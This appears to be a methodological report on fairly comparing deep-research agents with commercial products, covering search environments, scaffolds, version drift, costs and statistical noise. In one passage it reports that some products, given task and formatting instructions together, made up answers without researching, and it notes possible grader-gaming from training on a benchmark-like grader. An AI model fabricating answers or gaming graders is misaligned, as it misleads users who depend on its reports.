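| DeepResearchGym | The pages and their ranking | Open agents that normally use different search services |

### Whether stored pages predict live results

Bosse and colleagues ran agents based on 11 models on both the live web and RetroSearch, with scores from 0 to 1. The average was 0.39 live and 0.35 on stored pages. The five best models on the live web scored as follows:

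| Model | Live web | RetroSearch |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Across all 11 models, 49 of the 55 possible pairs keep the same order in both settings, giving a Kendall's tau-b of about 0.81. Among the top five, only 6 of the 10 pairs do. RetroSearch therefore separated strong models from weak ones well, but was less reliable at ordering closely matched strong models. Some of the changes in order are probably due to chance, since each agent attempted each task only twice.

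All these runs took place within two months, so the live web had little time to change after the pages were stored. These results can't show whether a score on old pages predicts live performance a year later. Bosse and colleagues expect to replace the stored pages periodically, partly because newer models will have learned later facts in training.

Ning and colleagues tested five open systems with their usual commercial search and again with DeepResearchGym, on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Bing. They took key points from the pages those people had clicked on and measured how many each report covered. GPT Researcher covered 60.6% with commercial search and 64.7% with DeepResearchGym. OpenDeepSearch's coverage rose from 32.9% to 42.8%, and it overtook Hugging Face's agent, which had been level with it. The rest of the ranking stayed the same.

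The key points were probably easier to find with DeepResearchGym because the clicked pages came from ClueWeb22, the same web crawl that supplied the 2022 collection used in this test. Its higher coverage therefore doesn't mean that it is the better search engine.

Averages also hid large changes on individual questions. Changing the search service changed the sources and sometimes the claims the agent made. An agent that cited its sources well on a question with one service often did not do so with the other. Holding the search environment fixed therefore matters more for comparing reports question by question than for producing a rough overall ranking.

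Accuracy on stored pages isn't an estimate of live accuracy. In BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.9% or 70.1%, depending on the retriever. With Google's live search, it scored 59.9%.

Chen, Faria and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence in *DR Tulu 2*. They trained some agents on the live web and others on a stored collection, then tested them all on the live web. To build the collection, they wrote research questions, predicted the searches that an agent would make, and downloaded the results once. Average live accuracy was:

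- 27.5% before training
- 35.4% after training on the live web
- 38.2% after training on stored pages

They conclude that training on stored pages involved no loss, although earlier work had found one. Using stored pages also reduced search fees from $4,548 to $17.52.

This is good evidence that agents can learn search skills on stored pages and use them on the live web, but it doesn't show that a test on stored pages would rank finished agents correctly. Chen, Faria and colleagues also found that training with a weaker retriever produced more persistent agents, which did better on the live web. A search environment can evidently be useful for training because it is harder than the real one, but being harder doesn't make it a good measure of real performance.

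### Separating the scaffold from the model

On 24 of the DRBench Pro questions, Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash both in their own scaffold and in LangChain's Open Deep Research, an open-source alternative. They also reported o3 Deep Research's results on the same questions:

| System | Knowledge coverage | Searches per question | Report length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research with V4 Flash | 57.1% | 134 | 7,130 words |
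| o3 Deep Research | 52.2% | Unknown | 5,344 words |
| Huang and colleagues' scaffold with V4 Flash | 45.4% | 10 | 1,437 words |

With the same model, Open Deep Research scored 11.7 points higher. It also beat o3 Deep Research by 5 points and came within 2 points of Claude Opus 5 with built-in search, the highest-scoring of the other systems on these questions.

But the 11.7 points aren't the effect of the scaffold alone. Open Deep Research searched the live web through Tavily, a commercial service. Huang and colleagues' scaffold searched a stored copy of Wikipedia and allowed at most 12 searches per question.

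Report length may also explain part of the gap. When Huang and colleagues asked for reports of about 1,200 words in another test, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank from 2,252 words to 1,198, and its coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. The Wikipedia-only search may have narrowed the gap, since the rubric came from Wikipedia.

Running Open Deep Research with the stored Wikipedia, and Huang and colleagues' scaffold with Tavily, would help explain the gap. Both scaffolds should run with a limit of 12 searches and again with a much higher one, because a low limit could badly hurt the results of a scaffold designed for 130 searches and a high limit could favor a scaffold just for searching more.

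With complete logs, evaluators can also tell whether an agent failed at finding facts or at writing them up. Huang and colleagues applied their rubric to both the pages that seven models retrieved and the models' final reports. Of the rubric items that the retrieved pages fully covered, 47% were not fully covered in the reports.

Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved a slightly broader range of material than Qwen3.8 Max (52.9% against 49.4% on the breadth measure), but its reports were much narrower (33.8% against 44.4%). A better search engine would not help an agent like that much. Its developer should instead improve the notes it keeps and the way it writes the report.

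### A factorial design

In a *factorial* experiment, the evaluator tests every combination of the parts being compared. With two models, two scaffolds and two retrievers, there are eight combinations. Here are invented scores for the share of required facts that each combination finds:

| Scaffold | Retriever | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | BM25 | 30% | 40% |
| Basic | Embedding | 40% | 50% |
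| Thorough | BM25 | 34% | 56% |
| Thorough | Embedding | 44% | 66% |

The average effect of each part is the average difference between pairs of cells that differ only in that part:

- **Model:** the large model adds 10, 10, 22 and 22 points, or 16 on average.
- **Scaffold:** the thorough scaffold adds 4, 4, 16 and 16 points, or 10 on average.
- **Retriever:** the embedding retriever adds 10 points every time.

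The scaffold adds 4 points for the small model and 16 for the large one, so its average gain of 10 points is misleading. Statisticians call this dependence on the model an *interaction*. It might arise because only the large model can follow the scaffold's longer plans.

Changing only one part at a time would miss the interaction between model, scaffold and retriever. The weakest combination scores 30%. On its own, the large model adds 10 points to that, the thorough scaffold adds 4 and the embedding retriever adds 10. If these gains added up, the strongest combination would score 54%, but it scores 66%.

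The table also shows how comparing two complete systems can mislead a developer about the models inside them. A local system with the small model, the thorough scaffold and the embedding retriever scores 44%, while a rival with the large model, the basic scaffold and BM25 scores 40%. The local system scores higher even though its model is weaker, and switching it to the large model would add 22 points.

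With 100 questions and three runs of each, the full design needs 2,400 runs. If that is too many, an evaluator could test the four combinations of model and scaffold with one retriever, then test the best two with the other. Every combination should get the same questions, so that none scores higher because its questions were easier.

A shared scaffold puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work with particular prompts and tools. Chen, Ma and colleagues gave all their models the same prompt except Search-R1, which kept its training prompt. A fair solution is to report each model's score in both the shared scaffold and the one its developer recommends.

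Evaluators can build a small stored collection for their own questions. For Marrow Bay, it should contain the pages cited by either the local system or the product, plus the results of many broad searches. A collection of only the pages that the local system found would be too easy for that system. The collection should include the builder's press release and other misleading sources, because a good agent has to deal with them.

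### Why commercial products are usually missing

The evaluator usually can't replace a commercial product's search engine. Bosse and colleagues couldn't connect any of the products they tested to RetroSearch, so they ran them by hand on the live web. Ning and colleagues have no DeepResearchGym scores for the Perplexity and OpenAI systems they tested. Perplexity covered 72.5% of the key points with its own search, compared with 60.6% for GPT Researcher with commercial search. These results don't show how much of that 12-point lead came from Perplexity's search engine.

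Testing the model behind a product can't replace testing the product itself. An evaluator can connect GPT-5 to BrowseComp-Plus through OpenAI's API, but would learn little from the result about the prompts, search engine and stopping rule that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

Google's agent is a partial exception, since developers can turn off its web access and supply their own documents. An evaluator could give a local agent the same documents and compare how well the two systems find and combine the facts in them. This comparison would still leave out Google's web search, which may be one of the main reasons to buy the product.

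## Comparisons with commercial products as sold

An evaluator usually has to test a commercial product as a customer would use it, by typing in a question and accepting whatever model and search engine the company is running that day. FutureSearch, the start-up that built RetroSearch, tested eleven products this way in spring 2025. Bosse and colleagues describe which products performed best and what went wrong.

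### FutureSearch's trial of eleven products

The products included the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, along with ordinary chatbots with web search. Some tasks required one figure, such as the number of Class II medical device recalls in US records. Others required a list or a table, such as the number of US software developer jobs each year from 2019 to 2023.

FutureSearch's staff ran each task once per product:

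1. They typed in the same prompt that they had given their own agents.
2. If the product asked a clarifying question, as OpenAI Deep Research always did, they answered "You decide." They approved Gemini's research plans without changes.
3. If ChatGPT offered two answers side by side, they took the one on the right.
4. They then sent a second prompt asking for the same answer in a machine-readable format, with no further research.
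5. They compared the two versions where they could, and corrected mistakes by hand.

They gave the formatting instructions in a second prompt because some products, when given the task and the instructions together, made up an answer without doing any research. But reformatting caused errors too. One product found 19 web addresses but listed only 17 in the formatted version, and others returned an empty file after finding a solution. Gemini never produced the right format, so the staff exported its reports and had another Gemini model convert them. The staff may have missed some small formatting errors, which would then count against a product's research.

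Only 66 of the 89 tasks could be used to test commercial products. For the other 23, someone had already published a carefully researched answer, and FutureSearch's own agents had to work it out again with that page blocked. These tasks can't be run fairly on a commercial product, because nobody outside the company that makes it can block a page inside it.

ChatGPT with the o3 model and ordinary web search came first, ahead of OpenAI's own Deep Research, which took much longer. Perplexity's standard Pro search also beat Perplexity Deep Research. Gemini's research mode, however, clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. Claude's research mode was slightly ahead of Claude with search, but in an informal account of the trial, FutureSearch (2025) judged that difference to be within the margin of noise.

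These products have all changed since, so the ranking is out of date. It was also imprecise at the time, because each product attempted 66 tasks only once, and one more right answer would raise its average by 1.5 points. The trial is large enough to support big differences, such as the one between ChatGPT with o3 and DeepSeek with search, which was near the bottom, but not to rank the products in the middle. Bosse and colleagues weren't confident that even ChatGPT's lead over their own o3 agent would hold up in a larger sample.

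They suggest that a research mode adds little when a task has simple criteria for success. That may not apply to information-dense questions. No system did well on the tasks most like such questions, which asked for the key evidence on a subject. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), a later test on medical guidelines, the best research agents scored 0.576 to 0.631, by contrast, while the best chatbots with search scored 0.527 to 0.529. The research agents were clearly better at covering the expected claims. Neither mode is reliably better, which is another reason to include ordinary search as a control.

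In the trial, o3 did better inside ChatGPT than in FutureSearch's simple agent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in the simple agent than in Anthropic's product. Claude's web version apparently couldn't read PDFs, which some tasks required. Developers who build a local agent can add a PDF reader themselves instead of waiting for the company to add one to its product.

FutureSearch's staff wrote a list of tips, partly to stop their agents from giving up too quickly, and a model chose tips from it before each run. Bosse and colleagues describe these tips only for their own agents. If the commercial products didn't get them, the comparison slightly favoured FutureSearch's agents.

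FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025), an earlier and much smaller test, included a more information-dense task. Deep Research had to make a table of Check Point's software products and the kinds of cyberattack each one addresses. It listed 34 of 45 products and got 118 of 170 cells right, or 69%. If each product had five cells, the full table needed 225, so Deep Research got only 52% of the full table right. The table gave no indication that 11 products were missing.

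All six tasks in that test ended in failure, probably because FutureSearch chose them as illustrations, so they don't give an error rate. FutureSearch's follow-up, *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, shows how much the result of a small comparison depends on the choice of question. Perplexity traced a claim about a shortage of cybersecurity workers to its original source, while OpenAI's product stopped too early. But on a question about excess deaths in the UK, both products struggled, and Perplexity repeated essentially the same search six times.

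### Unequal conditions in DRACO

Perplexity's DRACO benchmark, on which Perplexity's own agent came first, didn't test every company's system in the same form. Zhong and colleagues list how they reached each one and what it used:

| System | What they tested | Average time | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | The live service behind Perplexity's website | 245 seconds | 778,711 |
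| Gemini Deep Research | A preview for developers, from December 2025 | 592 seconds | 315,548 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | A version for developers, from June 2025 | 1,808 seconds | 44,587 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The plain model with search and code tools | 193 seconds | 691,338 |

In DRACO, only Perplexity's system was the product that customers use. Zhong and colleagues ran the others through an *API*, an interface that lets developers send requests from their own code. Anthropic didn't offer Claude's research mode through an API, so they tested Claude without that mode. DRACO therefore doesn't show how Perplexity compares with Claude's research product. Zhong and colleagues could have run the research mode by hand, as FutureSearch did.

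The OpenAI agent was already out of date when the results appeared. OpenAI's *Eine Einführung in Deep Research* (2025), a launch page that the company keeps updating, records a major update to the ChatGPT version on 10 February 2026, two days before the date on Zhong and colleagues' paper. OpenAI moved the product to GPT-5.2 that month, so a customer who read DRACO's score for o3 and then opened ChatGPT would have been using a different system.

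OpenAI's agent took more than seven times as long as Perplexity's, while Perplexity's used 17 times as many input tokens. It's hard to tell from these figures which did more work, because companies may count tokens differently, and if an agent sends its whole record back to the model before every step, the tokens from a single page are counted many times. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, warns that each scaffold counts steps and tokens in its own units, so comparisons between scaffolds are only a rough guide.

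Time isn't a stable measure either. OpenAI's o4-mini agent averaged 1,424 seconds on DRACO and 362 seconds on *MedProbeBench*. The tasks differed, and the load on OpenAI's servers may also have differed.

### The same model through a different door

Testing a product through its API is much easier than typing in questions by hand, so evaluators need to know how well API results predict what customers see. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat interface. They used new accounts, opened a fresh chat for each question, and submitted it both ways within seconds.

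Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the companies' chatbots. The ranking of the systems also changed, with an average correlation of 0.52 between the two routes. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.5% through the API, but in ChatGPT they scored 90.8% and 93.9%. Companies add hidden instructions to their chatbots, but adding publicly circulated versions of those instructions to the API requests barely reduced the accuracy gap.

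Part of the difference may arise because a company can run slightly different versions of a model under one name. The comparison also used ordinary benchmark questions, with web search turned off wherever possible. Search results are probably a bigger concern for research.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with their APIs by asking for product recommendations with search on. For the same query, ChatGPT and its API shared only 12.0% of their displayed source websites, and Gemini and its API shared 14.8%. Some of the difference is due to chance, since recommendations often changed when the team repeated a query. The displayed sources also may not include everything a system read. Still, with so little overlap, an API test can't replace a test of the product when sources matter.

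*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that even the phone app and website of one service cited different sources and gave answers of different lengths. The simplest rule is to test the version that the intended reader will use. A company planning to build a product into its own software should test the API, and a person choosing a subscription should test the website.

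### Versions that change during the test

A chatbot's behavior can change on its website while staying the same through its API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the website. Three months later, the API score was still about 75, but the website score had fallen almost to zero.

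New models also come out quickly. OpenAI lists the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a wider release of GPT-6 on 7 October, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A six-week comparison that autumn could have spanned all four releases.

Two customers may have different defaults on the same day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) said in October that some subscribers to its Work product might see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort while others saw GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

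Evaluators who choose an older ChatGPT research model by name have some control over the version, though OpenAI can still change the search engine or the hidden instructions. They are also not testing the current default, which most customers get.

Usage limits can also change the version being tested. The Decoder reported that in 2025, ChatGPT switched paying users to a lighter research model once they had used up their monthly allowance. The lighter model scored 45.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 51.5% for the standard one. An evaluator who didn't notice the switch would have mixed two products in one average. ChatGPT Plus allowed ten standard tasks a month, so one account would have needed six months to run 60 questions on the standard model. According to OpenAI, limits now vary by plan, and a counter shows how many tasks remain.

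### Clarifying questions

FutureSearch's reply to clarifying questions, "You decide", was quick and consistent, but it removed most of the benefit of asking. For Marrow Bay, a good question would be "Should the cost include the pipeline to the city?", because the answer determines whether the user wants 425 million euros or 398 million. A product that asks this has identified a real ambiguity, but after "You decide" it has to guess like every other system.

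*LiveResearchBench* aims for tasks that every reader will interpret the same way, because ambiguous questions make comparisons less fair. This works well for testing research skill, but real users often ask vague questions, and handling them is part of what a commercial product offers. DRACO's tasks allow no follow-up, so its scores don't reflect this ability.

An evaluator who wants to include clarifying questions in the comparison can write an answer sheet for each test question before the first run. The sheet describes what an imaginary user wants: the purpose of the report, the dates it should cover, and whether the cost includes the pipeline. The person running the test answers only from the sheet, and says "no preference" if the sheet doesn't cover a question. The local agent gets the same chance to ask questions.

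If the local agent can't ask clarifying questions, it will do worse on vague requests, as it would with real users. A second round that gives every system the full sheet of clarifying details at the start shows how much of the gap between the agent and the commercial products came from asking. If the gap disappears, the developer should add a clarifying step before changing anything else.

### A protocol for a local system

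Suppose a developer wants to know whether a local agent matches ChatGPT's research mode on 60 information-dense questions. The steps below would avoid most of the problems in the FutureSearch and DRACO comparisons.

**Developers should finish tuning their agent on separate questions before the comparison.** A developer can try hundreds of prompts on a local agent but can't retrain ChatGPT, so tuning on the test questions would help only the local agent. Choosing training questions from a public benchmark causes the same problem on that benchmark. *O-Researcher* (2026), an open agent from the phone maker OPPO, took some of its training questions from WideSearch, so a high score on WideSearch would be weak evidence of its ability.

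An agent trained on separate questions can still have an advantage on a benchmark. The *O-Researcher* team also trained its agent with a grader that scored reports on the same four qualities as DeepResearch Bench, then tested the agent on that benchmark. The agent may have become better at research, or better at getting high scores from that sort of grader. A final test should use a different grader and, if possible, a different kind of rubric.

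Evaluators should run both systems on the same question at about the same time, so that both search the same web, apart from differences between their search engines. They should also randomize the order of the questions, so that a version change partway through doesn't affect only one topic. If a product changes during the test, they should report the results from before and after the change separately, or start again.

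**Evaluators should record every visible detail of the version they test.** For a product, this means the date and time, subscription plan, model and effort setting, country, and whether the run used the website, app or API. For the local agent, it means the exact model file, code, prompts, and search service with its settings. Using new accounts with memory and personalisation turned off prevents earlier chats from affecting the answers.

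**Give both systems the same access to sources.** Three situations need different treatment:

- If a page contains a finished answer, blocking it for the local agent alone would be unfair. ChatGPT can limit a search to chosen websites, so an evaluator could give both systems the same list without that page. But a short list does much of the searching for them. Otherwise, it's better to drop the question, as FutureSearch did.
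- If the user pays for a journal or a database, both systems should get it. ChatGPT's research mode can connect to outside apps, and the evaluator can upload documents to many other products.
- If a company has its own licence for paid sources, customers are paying for that access and the product should keep it. The evaluator can report the questions that depend on those sources separately, so the developer knows whether to buy a subscription or improve the agent.

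FutureSearch asked each product to reformat its own answer, which mixed research with formatting. Reformatting every system's report with the same outside program avoids this. The program should also remove product names and distinctive citation marks, which could influence a grader. Counting the numbers and web addresses before and after reformatting is a simple check that would have caught the two missing addresses.

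Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran their test with an automated browser and warn that terms of service may restrict this, even for research, so it is worth checking each company's terms before automating a test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* bars customers from reselling access or using ChatGPT to power other companies' services. Running 60 questions by hand and publishing the scores does neither, but unusual activity can lead to a temporary restriction, which could interrupt a test.

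Publishing the evidence may be harder than collecting it. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), a study of search services, released its code, prompts and results but withheld the full records because of the providers' policies and the websites' rights. An evaluator in the same position can still publish the questions, the rubric, the grader's verdicts and the URLs of the cited pages.

### Failures and refusals

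Products sometimes stop halfway, return an empty report or decline to answer. When FutureSearch asked how many medals Chinese Taipei had won at the Special Olympics, DeepSeek refused to answer. A local agent may crash or run out of memory.

Leaving out failed runs can change which system scores higher. Suppose a product completes 57 of 60 questions and its reports contain an average of 70% of the required facts, while a local agent completes all 60 and averages 68%. The product scores higher on completed reports, but counting its three failures as zero lowers its average to 66.5%, below the local agent's. Both averages are worth reporting, because the first measures the quality of completed reports and the second measures what a user can expect from one attempt.

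The evaluator should also set a rule for retries before starting. If the developer restarts the local agent whenever it crashes but gives the product one attempt, the local agent will look more reliable than it is. A fair rule might allow each system one retry after a technical failure and none after a poor report. The evaluator should include the time and cost of failed attempts in each system's totals.

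Refusals and wrong answers need separate entries in the log. FutureSearch estimated from reading its results that 70% to 80% of failures on number-finding tasks were wrong answers rather than refusals. Some of those tasks had no reliable answer, so refusing was the right response. An agent that admits it can't find Marrow Bay's 2024 output does less harm to a reader than one that invents a figure, but both get the same score if only correct facts count.

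### Matching cost and time

Two systems at their default settings may spend very different amounts, so the evaluator should also compare them at equal cost. FutureSearch publishes the cost of each model on its benchmark at several effort levels. It doesn't include commercial products, but its June 2026 results show how the choice of setting can change the winner:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
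|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 0.553 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.540 | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 0.532 | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low | 0.514 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 0.498 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5, low | 0.496 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5, high | 0.481 | $0.39 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.013 higher than GPT-5.5 at high effort but 0.008 lower at 36 cents per task. Both differences are small and could be due to chance, but an evaluator who tested only one setting would have reported only one of them. Spending more doesn't always help, as GPT-5 scored lower at high effort than at low effort.

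The cost per report of a subscription depends on how often it is used. A $20 monthly subscription costs $2 per report for someone who requests ten reports a month and $20 for someone who requests one. The cost of a local agent should include the search service, the computer, and any model that reads pages or writes summaries. In a separate forecasting test, FutureSearch left out the cost of a shared service that summarised search results. That service made up 15% to 77% of the full bill, with the largest share for the cheapest models. At 77%, the full bill was more than four times the published cost. FutureSearch disclosed the omission, but its chart doesn't show it.

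Another option is to divide cost by the number of correct answers. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) compared two ways of answering questions about software and found that a correct answer cost 32 cents with one and 74 cents with the other. For research reports, the unit could be a correct required fact. If a product finds eight facts for $2 and a local agent finds five for 25 cents, each fact costs 25 cents from the product and 5 cents from the agent. But the local agent may be unable to find the other three facts at any price, so this ratio should never replace the recall score.

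Equal time is harder to arrange because most products don't let the evaluator set a time limit. The same software study treated its timing results cautiously because a few runs took far longer than the rest and the computing environment affected run times. The median and the slowest tenth of runs are more informative than the average. If a product usually finishes in ten minutes, the evaluator can give the local agent ten minutes and then ask for its report.

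### Equal budgets or each system at its best

The case for equal budgets is that almost any agent improves if it can search more, run several times and merge the results. Without a limit, the comparison may only show which agent had the larger budget. Equal budgets also suit a developer who wants to know whether a scaffold is efficient, or an organisation that has to pay for thousands of reports.

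However, nobody uses a system at an artificial budget. A company has usually tuned its product for one amount of searching, and a local agent may have a design that helps only with more searching. Someone buying a single report on a 400-million-euro plant will hardly care whether the report costs 25 cents or $5, so the right comparison for that buyer is between the best reports the systems can produce.

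An evaluator comparing systems at their best can easily favor their own agent, because they know how to get good results from it and may give the product only a default prompt. Bosse and colleagues used short, simple prompts throughout and limited their conclusions to such prompts. A fair test of each system at its best would allow the same effort on each, for example two hours of trying prompts and settings on practice questions.

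The choice of model is part of this problem. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested a forecasting agent on 142 prediction-market questions. The agent beat OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini research agents and Hugging Face's open one, at the lowest cost. But both it and the Hugging Face agent ran on GPT-5.4, a newer model than OpenAI's agents used, so only the win over the Hugging Face agent suggests a better scaffold.

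A local agent that depends on downloadable models is still at some disadvantage. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found a large gap on their LiveDRBench test between open-source agents and OpenAI Deep Research, which led with an F1 of 0.55. In a more recent forecasting test, run by FutureSearch in summer 2026, all the models searched the same stored pages. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 0.135, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.149, where a lower score means a smaller error. GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, which has released the weights of earlier GLM models.

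Some of that gap may come from more recent training data, since Claude Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026 and GLM-5.3's probably stops in July 2025. Forecasting is also a different task from report writing. In *MedProbeBench*, one of the two best research agents was MiroThinker-v1.5-pro, from the developer of the downloadable MiroThinker-30B. An evaluator can measure the disadvantage of using a downloadable model by running the local agent twice, once with that model and once with a leading closed model through an API. If only the second version matches the product, the scaffold is good enough and the downloadable model is causing the shortfall.

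For most purposes, it's best to compare both systems at their default settings first, because those are what people will use. A developer who claims that a local agent is "as good as" a product should show that it performs as well at those settings. If it performs worse there but does better at equal cost, the developer can still claim better value, as long as the report includes the facts readers need.

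## Chance variation and grader error

Suppose a local agent covers 62% of the required facts on 60 questions and a commercial product covers 58%. With different questions, or a second run of each system, the product might have scored higher. The evaluator needs to know how much these scores could vary by chance and whether the grader's mistakes biased them.

### What DRACO's ±0.3 covers

Chance affects a score in three ways:

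- **Questions:** another set on the same kinds of topics might suit one system better.
- **Runs:** an agent that gets the same question twice may search differently, find other pages and write a different report.
- **Grading:** a grader that reads the same report twice may give different verdicts.

Zhong and colleagues report that Perplexity scored 70.5 ± 0.3 on DRACO. A model graded the reports five times, and 0.3 is the standard deviation of the five results (roughly, their typical distance from the average). It therefore reflects only the variation between repeated gradings by the same model, and doesn't show how much the score would change with other tasks, a new run or a different grader. With GPT-5.2 as the grader, Perplexity scored 50.4.

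Scores probably vary much more with the choice of tasks than between repeated gradings. If a system's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 100 tasks has a *standard error*, or typical error, of 25/√100 = 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so Perplexity's would run from about 66 to 75. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini Deep Research, 59.8 to 59.0, is larger than ±0.3 but could easily disappear on a different set of 100 tasks.

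### How much repeated runs and gradings differ

*ModalSearcher* (2026) ran search agents five times on four sets of questions involving images, then had GPT-4o grade the answers from one run five times. For the paper's own agent, the standard deviation across runs was four to five times as large as across gradings. A weaker agent averaged 13.5% over its five runs on one question set. Regrading a single run gave an average of 16.4%, with a 95% interval of 16.05% to 16.75%, which lies entirely more than two points above the five-run average.

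Scores can vary about as much between gradings as between runs of the agent. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points across runs and 0.8 to 0.95 across gradings. *MiroEval* (2026) had a model grade deep-research reports on 30 tasks three times. Overall scores had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.6 points, but Gemini's factuality score went from 73.7 to 70.0 and then 72.7, probably because the grader searches the live web to check claims.

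Scores vary more from run to run when the set of questions is small. *AgentSWE* (2026) measured the same agent four times on BrowseComp and found a standard deviation of 10.4 points. An agent with a 50% probability of answering each question correctly would show that much variation by chance alone on a set of 23 questions.

Many individual results can also change between runs while the total score stays the same. In *ComponentBench* (2026), an agent that operates websites passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but it passed 17.3% of the tasks in only one of the runs. A developer who studies the failures from one run may spend time fixing problems that would not have recurred in the next.

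Setting a model's *temperature* to zero makes it always choose the most probable next token, but doesn't remove this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on individual tasks and found that the variation never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. It warns that a three-point gain from a single run could be pure chance.

Search engines also add variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that identical queries sent almost simultaneously returned noticeably different results, and that the differences were larger a week later. In *TaxoBench*, three runs of each model differed very little when the input was fixed, but more with live search.

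Switching graders can change scores far more than rerunning the same one. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models grade answers to 80 chatbot questions. With one grader and one answer per question, the choice of grader accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's average score. They propose rotating the graders so that each marks a fifth of the questions, which requires no more grading than using one.

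In a test with five gradings per question, a single grader disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of samples, compared with 20% for rotating graders. The panel can also be wrong, so rotation doesn't replace expert labels. In a comparison of two systems, the same grader should mark both reports on each question.

### Paired comparison

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, B isn't reliably better, because either score could easily change by five on another 100 questions.

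Giving both systems the same questions removes part of this uncertainty. A hard question lowers both scores and may leave the difference between them unchanged. The evaluator should therefore subtract one score from the other on each question, then calculate the standard error of those differences.

If two systems attempt different sets of 100 tasks and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, each average has a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points, so a lead must be about 7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the systems attempt the same 100 tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the differences on each task have a standard deviation of √(25² + 25² − 2 × 0.8 × 25 × 25), or 15.8 points. The standard error falls to 1.6 points, and a lead of about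 3 points is enough.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the required lead from 11 points to 8, and that averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, Wang found that run-to-run variation was usually larger than the variation between questions that remains after pairing. These tests have right and wrong answers, so the results may not hold for research reports.

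Paired comparison needs the score on every question, and evaluators who publish only averages prevent others from doing it.

### Six correct answers out of 60

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* compared four systems on the same 60 BrowseComp questions in 2025. Open Deep Research (ODR), Claude's research mode and Gemini Deep Research all scored 0%. ODR+, an improved version of ODR, answered six questions correctly, or 10%. The team had developed ODR+ on a separate set of 60 questions.

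The 95% interval is about 0% to 6% for a score of 0/60 and about 5% to 20% for 6/60. These separate intervals ignore the pairing, so their slight overlap is not a reliable sign that the difference could be chance.

The exact version of McNemar's test uses only the questions on which one system is right and the other is wrong. There are six here, and ODR+ was right on all of them. If the two systems were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and the chance of ODR+ being right on all six would be (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. Doubling this to allow for either system being right on all six gives p = 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

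At least six such questions are needed to reach that threshold. If ODR+ had missed one of its six, p would have been 0.06. The wins over ODR, Claude and Gemini also aren't independent evidence, because all three depend on the same six answers.

A significant result doesn't show why ODR+ did better. ODR+ gave 59 of its 60 answers in the format that BrowseComp's grader expects, while Claude and Gemini often wrote long reports, which the grader penalised. Without its formatting step, ODR+ fell from five correct answers to none on a test of 20 of the questions. This suggests that the format accounts for some of its lead over the commercial products.

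The tests on 20 questions are too small to show much about each component. Removing the formatting step gives p = 0.06 at best. Removing either the step that splits up questions or the one that revises the search plan left one correct answer out of 20, which gives p = 0.13 at best. The full ODR+ got five of these 20 questions right, but only six of all 60. If both figures come from the same run, a random choice of 20 questions would include five of the six only about 1% of the time.

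ODR+ answered 12 of 60 development questions correctly (20%) and 6 of 60 test questions (10%). The team suggests it may have tuned ODR+ too closely to the development set. That's possible, but with only 60 questions in each set, chance could also explain the drop.

### Floor and ceiling effects

ODR, Claude and Gemini all scored 0%, but they may still differ in ability. A system that can answer 2% of such questions has a 30% chance of getting none right out of 60. This is a *floor effect*, in which the questions are so hard that the scores can't separate weak systems from slightly better ones. Every system failed the same 54 of the 60 questions, so those questions contributed nothing to the comparison.

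A *ceiling effect* is the same problem caused by questions that are too easy. If a commercial product answers 58 of 60 questions correctly, a local agent with a perfect score can beat it on only two, which gives p = 0.5, so the test can't show that the local agent is better.

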